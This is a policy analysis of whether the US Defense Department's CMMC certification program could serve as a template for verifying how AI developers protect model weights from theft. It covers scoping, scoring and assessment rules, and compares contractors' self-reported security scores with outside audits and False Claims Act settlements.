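# Defense Contractor Cybersecurity Certification as a Template for Verifying AI Developer Security

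## What has to be verified, and the ways to verify it

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires contractors to prove they protect sensitive government information on their own computers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) does much the same for cloud services that federal agencies rent from private companies. Both programs rely heavily on private assessors, and a firm that doesn't pass may lose government business.

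Foreign states would also like to steal the model weights of companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Outsiders rely mostly on what a developer tells them to judge how well it guards its weights. Some researchers and lawmakers want outside certification instead, modeled on the defense program. Whether certification would reveal more depends on what an assessor would have to check and what each method of checking can detect.

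### Model weights and why theft is final

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, often many billions of them. During training, a program processes enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the model's answers. The model uses the finished numbers, called model weights, to compute a reply to whatever a user types. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement.

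Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training it. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computers to run the model and its architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights.

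RAND also had a practical reason for singling out the weights. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. But weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with a model need to run it, not to read or copy the files. A developer can therefore hope to monitor the few channels through which that much data could leave.

If that fails, the loss cannot be reversed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the copy can be copied again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes what happens when a developer publishes weights on purpose. Hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has stored a copy or posted it elsewhere still has it. The developer also cannot make anyone install a repaired version.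 Both limits would apply to stolen weights.

RAND, citing press accounts, pointed to two leading models that leaked and could not be recovered, one from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in early 2024, though it treated one of the two cases as debatable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible if leaks are counted separately from break-ins. The lack of confirmed thefts is less reassuring than it sounds, since a victim may not know of a theft and has little reason to announce one. The damage from a theft depends on what the stolen model can do that freely downloadable models cannot, and that advantage shrinks with time. The same report put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones.

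Rules on how people use AI would not stop someone who has stolen a model's weights. Developers enforce these rules through terms of service, filters on dangerous requests and account monitoring, which only cover use through the developer's own computers, not a stolen copy run elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly notes that once weights are published, the developer can no longer observe or trace their use, and users can remove labels meant to mark the model's output. A law against misuse would formally apply to the thief, but a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be held accountable under it and has no customers or reputation to lose.

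Two incidents reported in 2026 help to show how misusing access to a model differs from stealing its weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), a joint advisory from three US security agencies, describes how six Chinese firms sent millions of requests to American models and trained their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. This broke the American companies' terms of use, and the firms went through intermediaries to avoid detection, but every request passed through a service that the developer could try to monitor and block. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that outsiders reached a restricted Anthropic model without permission, reportedly by guessing where it was located. Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, the article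 describes access, which a developer can cut off, and not a copy of the weights, which would be beyond the developer's control.

### Four ways to check a promise

A weight security duty is an obligation on an AI developer to protect model weights from theft or tampering. It may come from a law, a contract or the developer's own promise. For example, a developer might promise to keep its weights safe from organized criminals and disloyal employees. Some developers have promised roughly this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while others have made no public commitment on security. The promise is vague about how capable the criminals are (RAND's scale of five security levels, running from amateurs to the most capable states, is one attempt to be more exact). But it is still a duty, and an outsider can check in four ways whether the developer keeps it.

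| Method | Who looks | Who pays | Evidence seen | What a false statement costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own disclosure | The developer; outsiders read the result | The developer | For outsiders, only what the developer publishes | Reputation, and a fine where a law forbids false statements |
| Self-assessment signed under legal liability | The firm's own staff | The firm | Internal systems and records, though the customer may see only the result | Damages and penalties, if someone can show that the signer knew or was reckless |
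| Third-party assessment | A private organization | Usually the firm under assessment | Documents, systems and staff interviews, within an agreed scope | Loss of the certification and of business that depends on it |
| Government inspection | Government employees | Usually the taxpayer, though some agencies charge fees | Much the same, sometimes without notice | Fines, loss of a contract or license, possible prosecution |

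Disclosure takes the least effort of these methods and reveals the least. Even an honest developer leaves gaps, because publishing its defenses in full would help attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the leading developers, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it; an exception covers reasonable statements made in good faith. ARI, an advocacy group arguing for stricter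 rules, correctly points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to discover false statements, which leaves the attorney general to rely on suspicion, the press and whistleblowers.

In a self-assessment, the firm judges whether it meets each requirement on a list, and an official affirms the result. If that affirmation is false and the firm is claiming government money, the False Claims Act lets the United States recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. The act applies only to those who knew a claim was false, avoided finding out, or were reckless about whether it was true, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes.

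Honest mistakes appear to be common. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares American security programs in fields from nuclear power to payment cards. One of these programs, the federal rules on health records, relied mainly on self-assessment in its early years. When the health department began auditing a sample of organizations on its own initiative, it found widespread noncompliance, and many of the organizations lacked basic safeguards. Audits of defense contractors in 2019 found similar failings. Mitch and colleagues conclude that even well-meaning organizations may fall short without independent checks. This suggests that heavier penalties for lying would solve only part of the problem.

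A third-party assessment brings in an organization that is neither the firm nor the government. How much it adds depends on what the assessor gets to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lowest, which they regard as current best practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet. An assessor that depends on the firm's fees also has a reason to be lenient. An outside check can also be done badly. Mitch and colleagues cite tests of the scanning tools that the payment card industry used to verify merchants' security, in which some scanners missed known vulnerabilities and merchants with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

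Government inspectors do not depend on the firm's fees. Lying to them on a material point is a federal crime, and lying in a signed statement to an agency may be one too. Inspectors may also know things that a private assessor does not, because governments hold classified intelligence about attackers. But they tend to lack time. The health records rules cover more than a million organizations, and at one point the department had 60 investigators. Far fewer companies develop the most advanced AI, so the number of inspectors should matter less for them. Finding inspectors who understand how a developer stores and runs its models may be harder.

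None of this shows that inspected firms suffer fewer thefts. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to say which kind of program protects best. Their narrower finding was that firms' unchecked claims about themselves were often wrong.

### Controls, standards and scope

An assessor needs a standard to compare the firm against. A standard is a set of requirements for controls, which are specific safeguards such as encrypting a disk or asking for a second proof of identity at login. Some standards prescribe the control ("encrypt the disk"), while others name only the result ("keep intruders from reading the disk"). Mitch and colleagues describe the trade-off between the two. An assessor can check a prescribed control with little argument, but the firm may meet the requirement and think no further about its security. A standard that names results leaves room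 for better or cheaper solutions, but the assessor has to judge what is good enough.

A firm that passes its assessment may receive a certification, a formal status that others can rely on for a stated period. They can rely on it only for the systems, people and sites that the assessment covers, which are called the assessment scope. For example, a firm might keep the same secret file on two servers, encrypt only the first, and present only that server for assessment. The assessor would confirm the encryption and issue an accurate certificate, but an intruder could still read the file on the unencrypted second server, which was outside the scope.

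Scope should depend on where the information is, not on what the firm prefers. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office, describes requirements for the most sensitive unclassified defense work. They cover any component that processes, stores or transmits the protected information, and any component that protects such a component. Under that rule the second server is in scope, and the firm has either misread the rule or lost track of its file. Losing track is a serious possibility with model weights, because a developer that serves a popular model around the clock has to keep the weights on many machines at once.

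The protocols for auditing AI developers are still unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked developing such protocols seventh among the field's most important tasks. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, as the paper discloses. That interest is a reason to treat the ranking with care, but little reason to think that settled protocols already exist.

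### Whose information it is

CMMC and FedRAMP are natural templates for verifying AI developers' security because both cover private firms that hold sensitive material on machines they run themselves, with foreign states among the likely thieves. GAO reports that the Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, and in 2025 US intelligence agencies warned that state-backed attackers were targeting these companies for sensitive information. Cloud services that hold federal agencies' data are an obvious target for the same attackers. An AI developer guarding its model weights against a foreign intelligence service faces the same kind of opponent. However, the two programs protect the government's information, whereas model weights are the developer's own property.

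The difference in ownership affects what CMMC's central definition covers. Much of what the program protects is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* limits the term to information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf. It expressly excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems and did not get from, or make for, the government. Weights that a company trains for its own business are therefore not CUI, however dangerous their theft would be.

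The government therefore lacks its usual way of enforcing security rules when an AI developer sells it nothing. The CUI regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, binds federal agencies directly and private recipients only through the agreements they sign. A contractor accepts the security rules because it wants the contract, and a false statement about its compliance can make its request for payment a false claim. A developer that sells nothing to the government has not signed such an agreement or requested payment.

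Ownership also changes the incentives. A company has more reason to guard its own most valuable asset than somebody else's missile drawings, and Mitch and colleagues give this as an argument for leaving developers alone. But they also note that security takes time in a race among developers, and that much of the harm from a theft could fall on people outside the company. In that last respect, stored model weights are more like a chemical plant than a defense contractor's file server. The United States imposed security standards on high-risk chemical plants by law, without needing a contract, but the legal authority expired in 2023 and the government can no longer enforce them.

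## How a CMMC Level 2 assessment works

CMMC mostly checks for safeguards that contractors were already required to have. Since 2016, a standard clause in federal contracts has required companies to apply 15 basic safeguards to federal contract information, meaning nonpublic information that the government provides or a company produces under a contract. Another clause requires defense contractors to apply 110 safeguards to CUI. After the 2019 audits found contractors falling short, Congress ordered the Defense Department to develop a framework for its suppliers' cybersecurity.

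The department launched CMMC in 2020. GAO reports that contractors, roughly three-quarters of which are small businesses, objected to its complexity and to the price of outside assessments. The department announced a simpler version in 2021 and made it a regulation, 32 CFR Part 170, in October 2024. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the regulation's text in the government's online eCFR, sets out the levels, the assessors' procedure and the scoring.

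A companion rule, the Defense Department's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), put CMMC into contracts from November 10, 2025. Officials may not award a contract to a firm without a current CMMC status at the level they requested. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt. The department planned to phase in the requirement over three years, but in July 2026 it suspended the second phase, which would have made outside certification a regular condition of award. Contracts may now require only self-assessments, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, though the government will still assess some firms itself.

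### The three levels

The official who needs the work done chooses the level, based largely on how sensitive the information is. Level 2 takes its 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171, the federal standard for protecting CUI on contractors' systems. A firm either assesses itself against these requirements or hires a C3PAO, a private organization authorized to conduct CMMC certification assessments. DIBCAC, the department's own team of assessors, conducts Level 3 assessments.

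| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor | How often | Expected share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The firm | Every year | 62% |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI outside the defense categories | 110 | The firm | Every three years | 2% |
| 2, certified | Defense-related CUI | The same 110 | A C3PAO | Every three years | 35% |
| 3 | CUI for the most critical programs | The same 110, plus 24 | A C3PAO for the 110, then DIBCAC for the 24 | Every three years | 1% |

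The department forecast these shares for the program's fourth year. It expected almost every firm with CUI to need an outside assessment. The two versions of Level 2 differ only in who does the assessing, so comparing them is a good way to see what an outside assessor adds. Both use the same standard, so the standard cannot explain a difference between a firm's own score and a C3PAO's.

### Finding the information and drawing the scope

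Suppose a machine shop with 40 employees wants to make brackets for a military aircraft. The drawings are CUI, and the contract requires Level 2 certification.

The shop must first work out where the drawings would go. The rule covers even printing a drawing or keeping it on paper, so the shop's list might include its email, a shared drive and its backups, the engineers' laptops and a filing cabinet. This is harder if the information isn't labeled properly. Contractors have complained to the Pentagon that it marks CUI inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

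Next the shop draws the assessment scope by sorting its equipment into five categories, which the Defense Department's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) explains:

- **CUI assets** hold or handle the drawings, like the engineers' laptops. The assessor checks them against all 110 requirements.
- **Security protection assets** defend the others. They include the firewall and any outside company that runs the shop's security. The assessor applies only the requirements relevant to what they do.
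- **Contractor risk managed assets** could handle CUI, but the shop's policies say they should not. An example is a sales computer on the same network as the drawings. If the shop has documented it well enough, the assessor does not test it. If doubts arise, the assessor may make a limited check, which must not add materially to the length or cost of the assessment.
- **Specialized assets** can handle CUI but are impossible to secure fully, such as a computer-controlled milling machine. The assessor reads what the shop has written about managing them and goes no further.
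- **Out-of-scope assets** cannot handle CUI and do not protect anything that does. A payroll system on a separate network would qualify.

The lenient treatment of the sales computer and the milling machine is understandable, since a small shop can't replace a costly machine just because its software is old. But an intruder who gets into the sales computer can ignore the policy that keeps drawings off it, and the milling machine may contain the exact shape of the part. The same categories would be riskier at an AI developer. A researcher's workstation that could reach the model weights might escape testing because the developer had written a good policy against using it that way.

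The shop can also narrow the scope. It could, for example, keep the drawings on six computers behind their own firewall and seek certification for that enclave alone. The guide allows physical separation, with no connection, or logical separation, in which software or network equipment blocks the transfer of data. An enclave costs less to assess and leaves fewer places to steal a drawing from, but the certificate covers only those six computers and whatever protects them.

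The requirements also apply to outside firms. If the shop stores drawings with a cloud service, that service must meet FedRAMP's Moderate standard or an equivalent. If the shop sends the files to a plating company that keeps them on its own computers, the plating company also needs a Level 2 certification.

### Writing the security plan

The shop then writes a system security plan, which describes the systems in scope, how they connect to other systems and how the shop meets each requirement. It also prepares an equipment inventory and a network diagram. The assessors cannot complete the assessment without an up-to-date security plan.

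The plan is the firm's own account of itself, and the assessors use it to learn where to look and what to expect. For most of what they examine, they can compare the plan with the equipment, but for the milling machine they have little besides the plan.

### Examining, interviewing and testing

The C3PAO sends at least two certified assessors. The lead assessor must have five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing. Another certified assessor from outside the team reviews the quality of its work. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Updates Coming to the CMMC Level 2 Procedural Guide in December* (2025) describes daily meetings with the firm to review progress and a closing meeting to present the findings.

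Each of the 110 requirements has assessment objectives, statements that must all be true for the firm to meet the requirement. The Defense Department's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024) lets assessors check these statements by examining documents, equipment or activities; interviewing staff; and testing a safeguard by operating it and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

The guide illustrates the difference with the requirement to identify a system's users. Employees can explain how the system identifies them, and a written procedure can give the details, but both could be wrong. By watching an employee log in, the assessor can see whether the system works as described. According to the guide, most objectives will likely need a test of this kind. Draft policies do not count as evidence, and a firm that fails to meet one objective fails the whole requirement.

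Assessors still have a lot of discretion. They don't have to use all three methods for every objective, and they may choose the cheapest approach that gives them enough confidence. They also decide how many laptops to inspect or employees to interview. *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments* (2026) points out that the program offers relatively little guidance on this, so firms with similar security could get different results. For example, if one of the shop's 30 laptops is unencrypted, an assessor who picks three at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

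The rules for handling evidence are stricter. For six years, the shop must keep the files it showed the assessors. It must also compute a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The C3PAO uploads the hashes to a government database. The government can then check years later whether a file is the one the assessors saw, without storing the file itself. AI developers would be reluctant to give outsiders detailed descriptions of their defenses, so they might find this arrangement easier to accept.

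If the assessors find a requirement unmet, the shop can offer more evidence during the assessment and for ten business days afterward, as long as it has not received the final report.

### How the scoring works

A firm starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it does not meet. The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* sets the deductions by how much damage a gap could do:

- **Five points** for a gap that could let an intruder exploit the network significantly or remove CUI from it. This applies to 42 requirements.
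- **Three points** for a gap with a specific and confined effect. This applies to 14.
- **One point** for a gap with a limited or indirect effect. This applies to 51.

A firm that falls short on multifactor login or encryption loses three or five points for each, depending on how much it has done. The remaining requirement, the security plan, has no point value because the assessment cannot be done without it. A firm that had a plan but met none of the other requirements would score −203.

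A firm that meets all 110 requirements earns final status. A firm that falls short may still earn conditional status if it scores at least 88 points, which is 80 percent of the maximum, and the rule allows its remaining gaps to stay open. Generally, only gaps worth one point may stay open. The exception is encryption that works but lacks federal validation, which is a three-point gap.

Suppose the machine shop encrypts its drawings with software that the government has not validated. It also has five one-point gaps: computers don't lock when idle, their clocks don't follow a common time source, employees can reuse old passwords, nobody has rehearsed the response to a break-in, and storage media carry no CUI markings. The shop loses three points for the encryption and five for the other gaps, so it scores 102 out of 110. All six gaps are allowed, so the shop gets conditional status and can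 win the contract right away.

The shop then has 180 days to close the six gaps and have a C3PAO confirm that they are closed. The C3PAO checks only those six. If the shop misses the deadline, its conditional status expires. It can't win further contracts that require certification until it earns a new status, and the department can use the ordinary contractual remedies on the shop's existing contract.

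A competing shop's only gap is that it requires multifactor login from administrators and people working remotely, but not from everyone else. It loses three points and scores 107, yet it gets no status at all, because the exception for three-point gaps covers only encryption. A firm with 23 one-point gaps would also fail, because its score of 87 would be too low.

A firm must close even some one-point gaps before it can get conditional status. These are gaps in the Level 1 requirements on connections to outside systems, publicly posted information, visitors, and physical access. The other Level 1 requirements are worth more than one point, so no firm can get a conditional Level 2 certificate while it lacks any of Level 1's basic safeguards.

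A certification scheme for model weights could borrow CMMC's scoring method, but it would need its own point values, because CMMC's reflect a judgment about defense contractors' networks. Blocking network traffic unless the firm has specifically allowed it is worth five points. Controlling where CUI may flow within and between systems is worth one, as is protecting CUI in storage. A contractor could leave both of these one-point requirements unmet for 180 days while holding a conditional certificate. Yet control over the flow of data is one of the most important safeguards for a developer guarding model weights.

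### What a certificate establishes

A final Level 2 certificate means that a C3PAO found, based on the evidence it examined, that the systems in scope met every applicable requirement. The status lasts up to three years, counted from the date of the conditional status if there was one.

A firm can score 110 and still have known weaknesses. The assessor counts a requirement as met if it does not apply, or if the firm falls short only because of a "temporary deficiency", a flaw that appeared after the firm put the safeguard in place and that it has a documented plan to fix. For example, a firm's encryption software may need a security patch when the government has validated only the unpatched version. Installing the patch is safer, so it would be unreasonable to penalize the firm for it. But the rule sets no standard limit on how long a temporary deficiency may last. Equipment that cannot be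 made fully compliant can count as an "enduring exception", which the assessor also scores as met if the firm's system security plan describes it.

Level 2 does not require a penetration test, in which hired specialists attack a system as an intruder would and may combine several small weaknesses to reach something valuable. The assessor's tests are narrower. They might confirm that the login system rejects a wrong password and that the firewall blocks forbidden traffic, without showing whether an attacker could get around both. The firm does have to scan its systems for known vulnerabilities, which finds some of the problems a penetration test would.

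CMMC uses Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, which dates from February 2020, although NIST has since published Revision 3. The Defense Department's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards* explains that assessments will stay on Revision 2 until the department adopts Revision 3 through formal rulemaking, and that the department will also need a new scoring method. Keeping the standard fixed is fair to contractors, who need stable requirements and time to prepare, but it means the requirements lag behind attackers' methods. That delay would matter more for AI developers, whose systems and adversaries' tools are changing quickly.

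### The yearly affirmation

After the assessment, the main assurance comes from the firm. A senior official responsible for compliance must affirm that the firm has implemented all the requirements and will maintain them. The official does this after each assessment, after the firm closes any gaps, and then every year. Without an up-to-date affirmation, the firm is not eligible for contracts that require Level 2 status. A false affirmation can expose the firm to liability under the False Claims Act.

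The affirmation also covers ordinary changes, so the machine shop does not need a new assessment if it adds laptops within the existing boundary and manages them according to its security plan. Significant changes to the boundary or design of its network, for example through a merger with another company, require a new assessment.

The department's draft of the contract rule would have required contractors to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of any "lapses in information security" or change in their certification status. Companies objected that they could not tell what counted as a lapse, and some argued that existing rules on reporting cyber incidents were enough. The department dropped the requirement, saying that incident reports and the yearly affirmation would protect its information.

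That answer is only partly convincing, because the department learns of a break-in from an incident report after it happens, whereas notice of a lapse might have helped prevent it. If the shop switches off multifactor login a month after its assessment, its status is no longer "current" under the contract rule's definition, but the department may not find out until the next affirmation, and then only if the official knows and is honest. The department can also send DIBCAC to investigate a firm, and DIBCAC's findings override the certificate, but someone must first question the firm's status.

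### How Level 3 differs

Level 3 is for CUI connected with the department's most critical programs and technologies. It adds 24 requirements, which the department chose from the 35 in another NIST publication, SP 800-172. They are meant to defend against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, who pursue a target for a long time and adapt to its defenses.

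Many of them assume that an attacker may already have got in. The firm must run a security operations center around the clock, have a response team that it can deploy within 24 hours, and search its systems for intruders who have escaped detection. It must also manage the risk that an attacker will reach it through a supplier. It must conduct penetration tests at least once a year or when it makes significant security changes. The firm is responsible for these tests, so the rule does not require the government's assessors to attack the system.

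Before a Level 3 assessment, a firm needs a final Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO, with no gaps left open, covering at least the same systems. DIBCAC then assesses the 24 additional requirements and may recheck any of the original 110. If it finds one of those 110 unmet, it can pause or end the assessment. The milling machine no longer gets special treatment at Level 3, since DIBCAC assesses specialized equipment against the Level 3 requirements and makes limited checks against those of Level 2.

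The scoring is simpler, with one point for each requirement. Conditional status also requires a score of 80 percent, which means meeting at least 20 of the 24 requirements, and the firm again has 180 days to close the gaps. Seven requirements can't be among those gaps, including the security operations center, the response team and the plan for supply-chain risks.

Level 3 is therefore a closer model than Level 2 for protecting weights from foreign governments, though the department expected only about 1 percent of firms to need it. A proposal to certify AI developers "like defense contractors" could mean either level. Level 2 would have a private assessor check general safeguards, while Level 3 would add government assessors and defenses designed for the attackers that developers have most reason to fear.

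## Contractors' self-reported scores against outside checks

Defense contractors had until the end of 2017 to meet the 110 requirements. For years afterward, the Defense Department mostly took their word that they had done so. But outsiders did examine some contractors' systems, and comparing their findings with the firms' claims is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether firms report accurately on their own security.

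### The inspector general's audit

In June 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to check whether contractors were protecting CUI on their own networks. The inspector general published the results in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors chose 26 of the 12,075 firms with contracts worth $1 million or more, then set aside 17 whose contracts had expired, involved no CUI, or kept it on government networks. They examined the remaining nine, plus one firm from an earlier audit. One of these ten used government equipment, and the audit discusses only a security incident there, so its findings on safeguards concern nine firms.

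All nine audited contractors had security gaps. Eight were slow to lock idle computers and did not limit failed logins, and seven allowed weak passwords. Six did not fix known vulnerabilities promptly, and six did not protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) on removable media. Two did not look for vulnerabilities. The audit's summary lists seven firms without proper multifactor login, but its detailed text describes multifactor login gaps at all nine.

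An administrator at one firm without multifactor login said that it was a financial hardship for small businesses. Officials at another thought they didn't need it because their building had strong physical security. Both firms had accepted contracts that required multifactor login but decided they could do without it, at least for the time being, though neither explanation suggests fraud.

Nine firms are too few to give a failure rate for all 12,075, and the auditors did not choose them statistically. The counts for passwords and lockouts deserve less weight than the others because the department's technology office disputed the standard behind them. The auditors wanted passwords of at least 15 characters and a lock after 15 minutes or three failed attempts, but the office replied that the rules on CUI did not allow it to require that much. There was no such dispute about the unpatched vulnerabilities.

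The audit also faulted the department, whose contracting offices had no process for checking a firm's security before awarding a contract and did not always know which contracts involved CUI. A contractor that ignored the requirements therefore had little reason to expect anyone to notice. GAO describes CMMC as the department's response to this audit.

### What the government's own assessors found

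The audit could test only a general promise to comply, because contractors did not yet report scores. Since November 2020 they have had to post a score, on the scale from −203 to 110, in a government database called the Supplier Performance Risk System. According to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*, the Pentagon assigned "low" confidence to a score that came from the firm alone and "medium" confidence if DIBCAC had gone through the security plan with the firm.

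By about mid-2022, DIBCAC had assessed some 300 firms. According to John Ellis, an official at its parent agency quoted in Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*, only about 25 percent of them met all 110 requirements. About 20,000 companies were in the database of self-reported scores by then, and Ellis said it showed the opposite, with many scores that were "very, very, very high". He worried that companies were not doing what they had said they would, and that the scores gave both them and the government a false sense of security.

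The 25 percent figure does not measure how often firms misreport their scores. A firm that met 109 requirements counts as a failure, as does one that met 20. A firm that posted a score of 60 and received a 60 from DIBCAC would be noncompliant but honest. Measuring misreporting would require comparing each firm's posted score with DIBCAC's score for the same firm.

The 300 firms were also not a random sample. The first were volunteers, according to the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which runs DIBCAC. King, writing as the center's director in *DCMA Contributes to Cybersecurity Through DIBCAC*, adds that DIBCAC began with large companies. Volunteers and large companies were probably better prepared than most contractors, so the true rate of full compliance may have been below 25 percent. But DIBCAC also selects firms through a "prioritization process", according to the Defense Department's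 October 2024 Federal Register notice of the CMMC rule, which could bias the figure in either direction.

Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, ranked the requirements that firms most often failed to satisfy. The first was federally validated encryption, and failing it is a fairly mild gap if the encryption worked and lacked only the validation. The next four were multifactor login, fixing system flaws, assessing risk and scanning for vulnerabilities, and an intruder could exploit gaps in any of them. Multifactor login had also been a common failing in 2019. Sera-Brynn, a consultancy that assessed contractors, blamed the slow adoption of multifactor login on cost, complexity and inconvenience.

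### How the False Claims Act works

Much of the public evidence comparing contractors' own scores with outsiders' scores comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages for knowingly or recklessly false claims.

The false claim is usually the request for payment. A contractor that has agreed to meet the 110 requirements, knows it hasn't met them, and still bills the government may be liable even if its work was otherwise excellent. A false score is then useful evidence of what the firm knew and what it wanted the government to believe.

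The Act also lets a private citizen who knows of a fraud file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf. The Justice Department investigates and can join the case. If the case succeeds, the whistleblower receives between 15 and 30 percent of what the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents such clients. The reward helps the government get information it would otherwise lack, since the people who know a score is wrong generally work for the company that posted it.

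In 2021, the Justice Department announced a campaign to use the Act against poor cybersecurity. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSECORP's March 2025 settlement as only the ninth under the campaign, and the third to focus on NIST's controls.

### MORSECORP

MORSECORP is a private company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that had contracts with the Army and Air Force. On January 21, 2021, it reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), the company did not have a consolidated security plan for each of its systems up to that date. It was also using an outside company to host its email without ensuring that the host met FedRAMP's Moderate standard or an equivalent.

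In May 2022 MORSECORP hired a cybersecurity consultant to look for gaps. On July 27 the consultant reported a score of −142, with about 22 percent of the controls fully in place. That was 246 points below the company's self-reported score, on a scale that spans 313 points. The systems may have changed in the 18 months between the two assessments, but ordinary changes seem unlikely to explain much of the difference.

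The settlement agreement does not explain how MORSECORP arrived at its score of 104, and the company may have believed it at the time. Leaving that score in the government's database for almost 11 months after the consultant's report is harder to excuse. In January 2023 Kevin Berich, the company's head of security, filed a sealed complaint, and in March the government served a subpoena. MORSECORP did not post a new score, a 57 from an outside assessor, until June 15, 2023. Outside scores of 82 and 110 followed, the last in May 2024. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) identifies this as the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to correct its score promptly after an outside assessment.

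The company paid $4.6 million, half of it restitution, and admitted the facts above. Berich received $851,000, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, and the company paid nearly $200,000 more toward Berich's legal costs. The settlement did not rule out criminal charges or claims against individuals.

MORSECORP paid a consultant for an outside assessment, and the consultant gave it a terrible score. But the consultant reported to MORSECORP, and the government heard about the company's failings from Berich. An AI developer that hires a security firm and keeps the results to itself may learn something useful, but outsiders would be no better informed. An outside check can verify the developer's security to them only if the assessor also reports to someone other than the client.

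### Other settlements

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, reported a perfect 110 in October 2021. DIBCAC assessed it in 2024 and scored it at −170, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). The 280-point difference is larger than MORSECORP's. LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 without admitting liability, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that the claims are only allegations. Unusually, the case grew out of a government assessment rather than a whistleblower's complaint.

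In the largest of the recent cases, ILC Dover and a related company, which make aerospace equipment, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 they stored sensitive data with a cloud company without proper safeguards and lacked the security plans that their contracts required. ILC Dover's former director of cybersecurity, who brought the case, will receive $2.35 million. The parent company, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, did not admit liability and said that it fixed the problems by October of that year, about four months after the purchase.

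Honeywell Aerospace, a far larger contractor, also agreed to pay about $2 million over similar allegations, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026).

Most of the gaps in these cases were easy to find, since an assessor who asks for a security plan will soon discover that there isn't one. The case against Georgia Tech's research corporation raised the harder problem of assessment scope, at least as the anonymous website Forensic Legibility Examiner describes it. The corporation allegedly reported a score of 98 for a "virtual" campus-wide system, while the laboratory that did the military research had gone years without a security plan. An outside assessor could have made the same mistake by accepting the client's description of what to assess.

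MORSECORP and LOGZONE each paid exactly twice the restitution, which is less than triple damages. LOGZONE's settlement equaled about three-quarters of the more than $682,000 it had received under its contracts. Contractors in a 2026 survey budgeted an average of $155,204 a year for compliance. At that rate, compliance over the roughly four years of LOGZONE's alleged violations would have cost more than the settlement. A company of LOGZONE's size might have spent much less than average, though, and the settlement figure excludes its legal fees and any business it lost. Still, a firm that cared only about money and thought it was unlikely to be caught might well have taken the risk.

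### Record scores, shaken confidence

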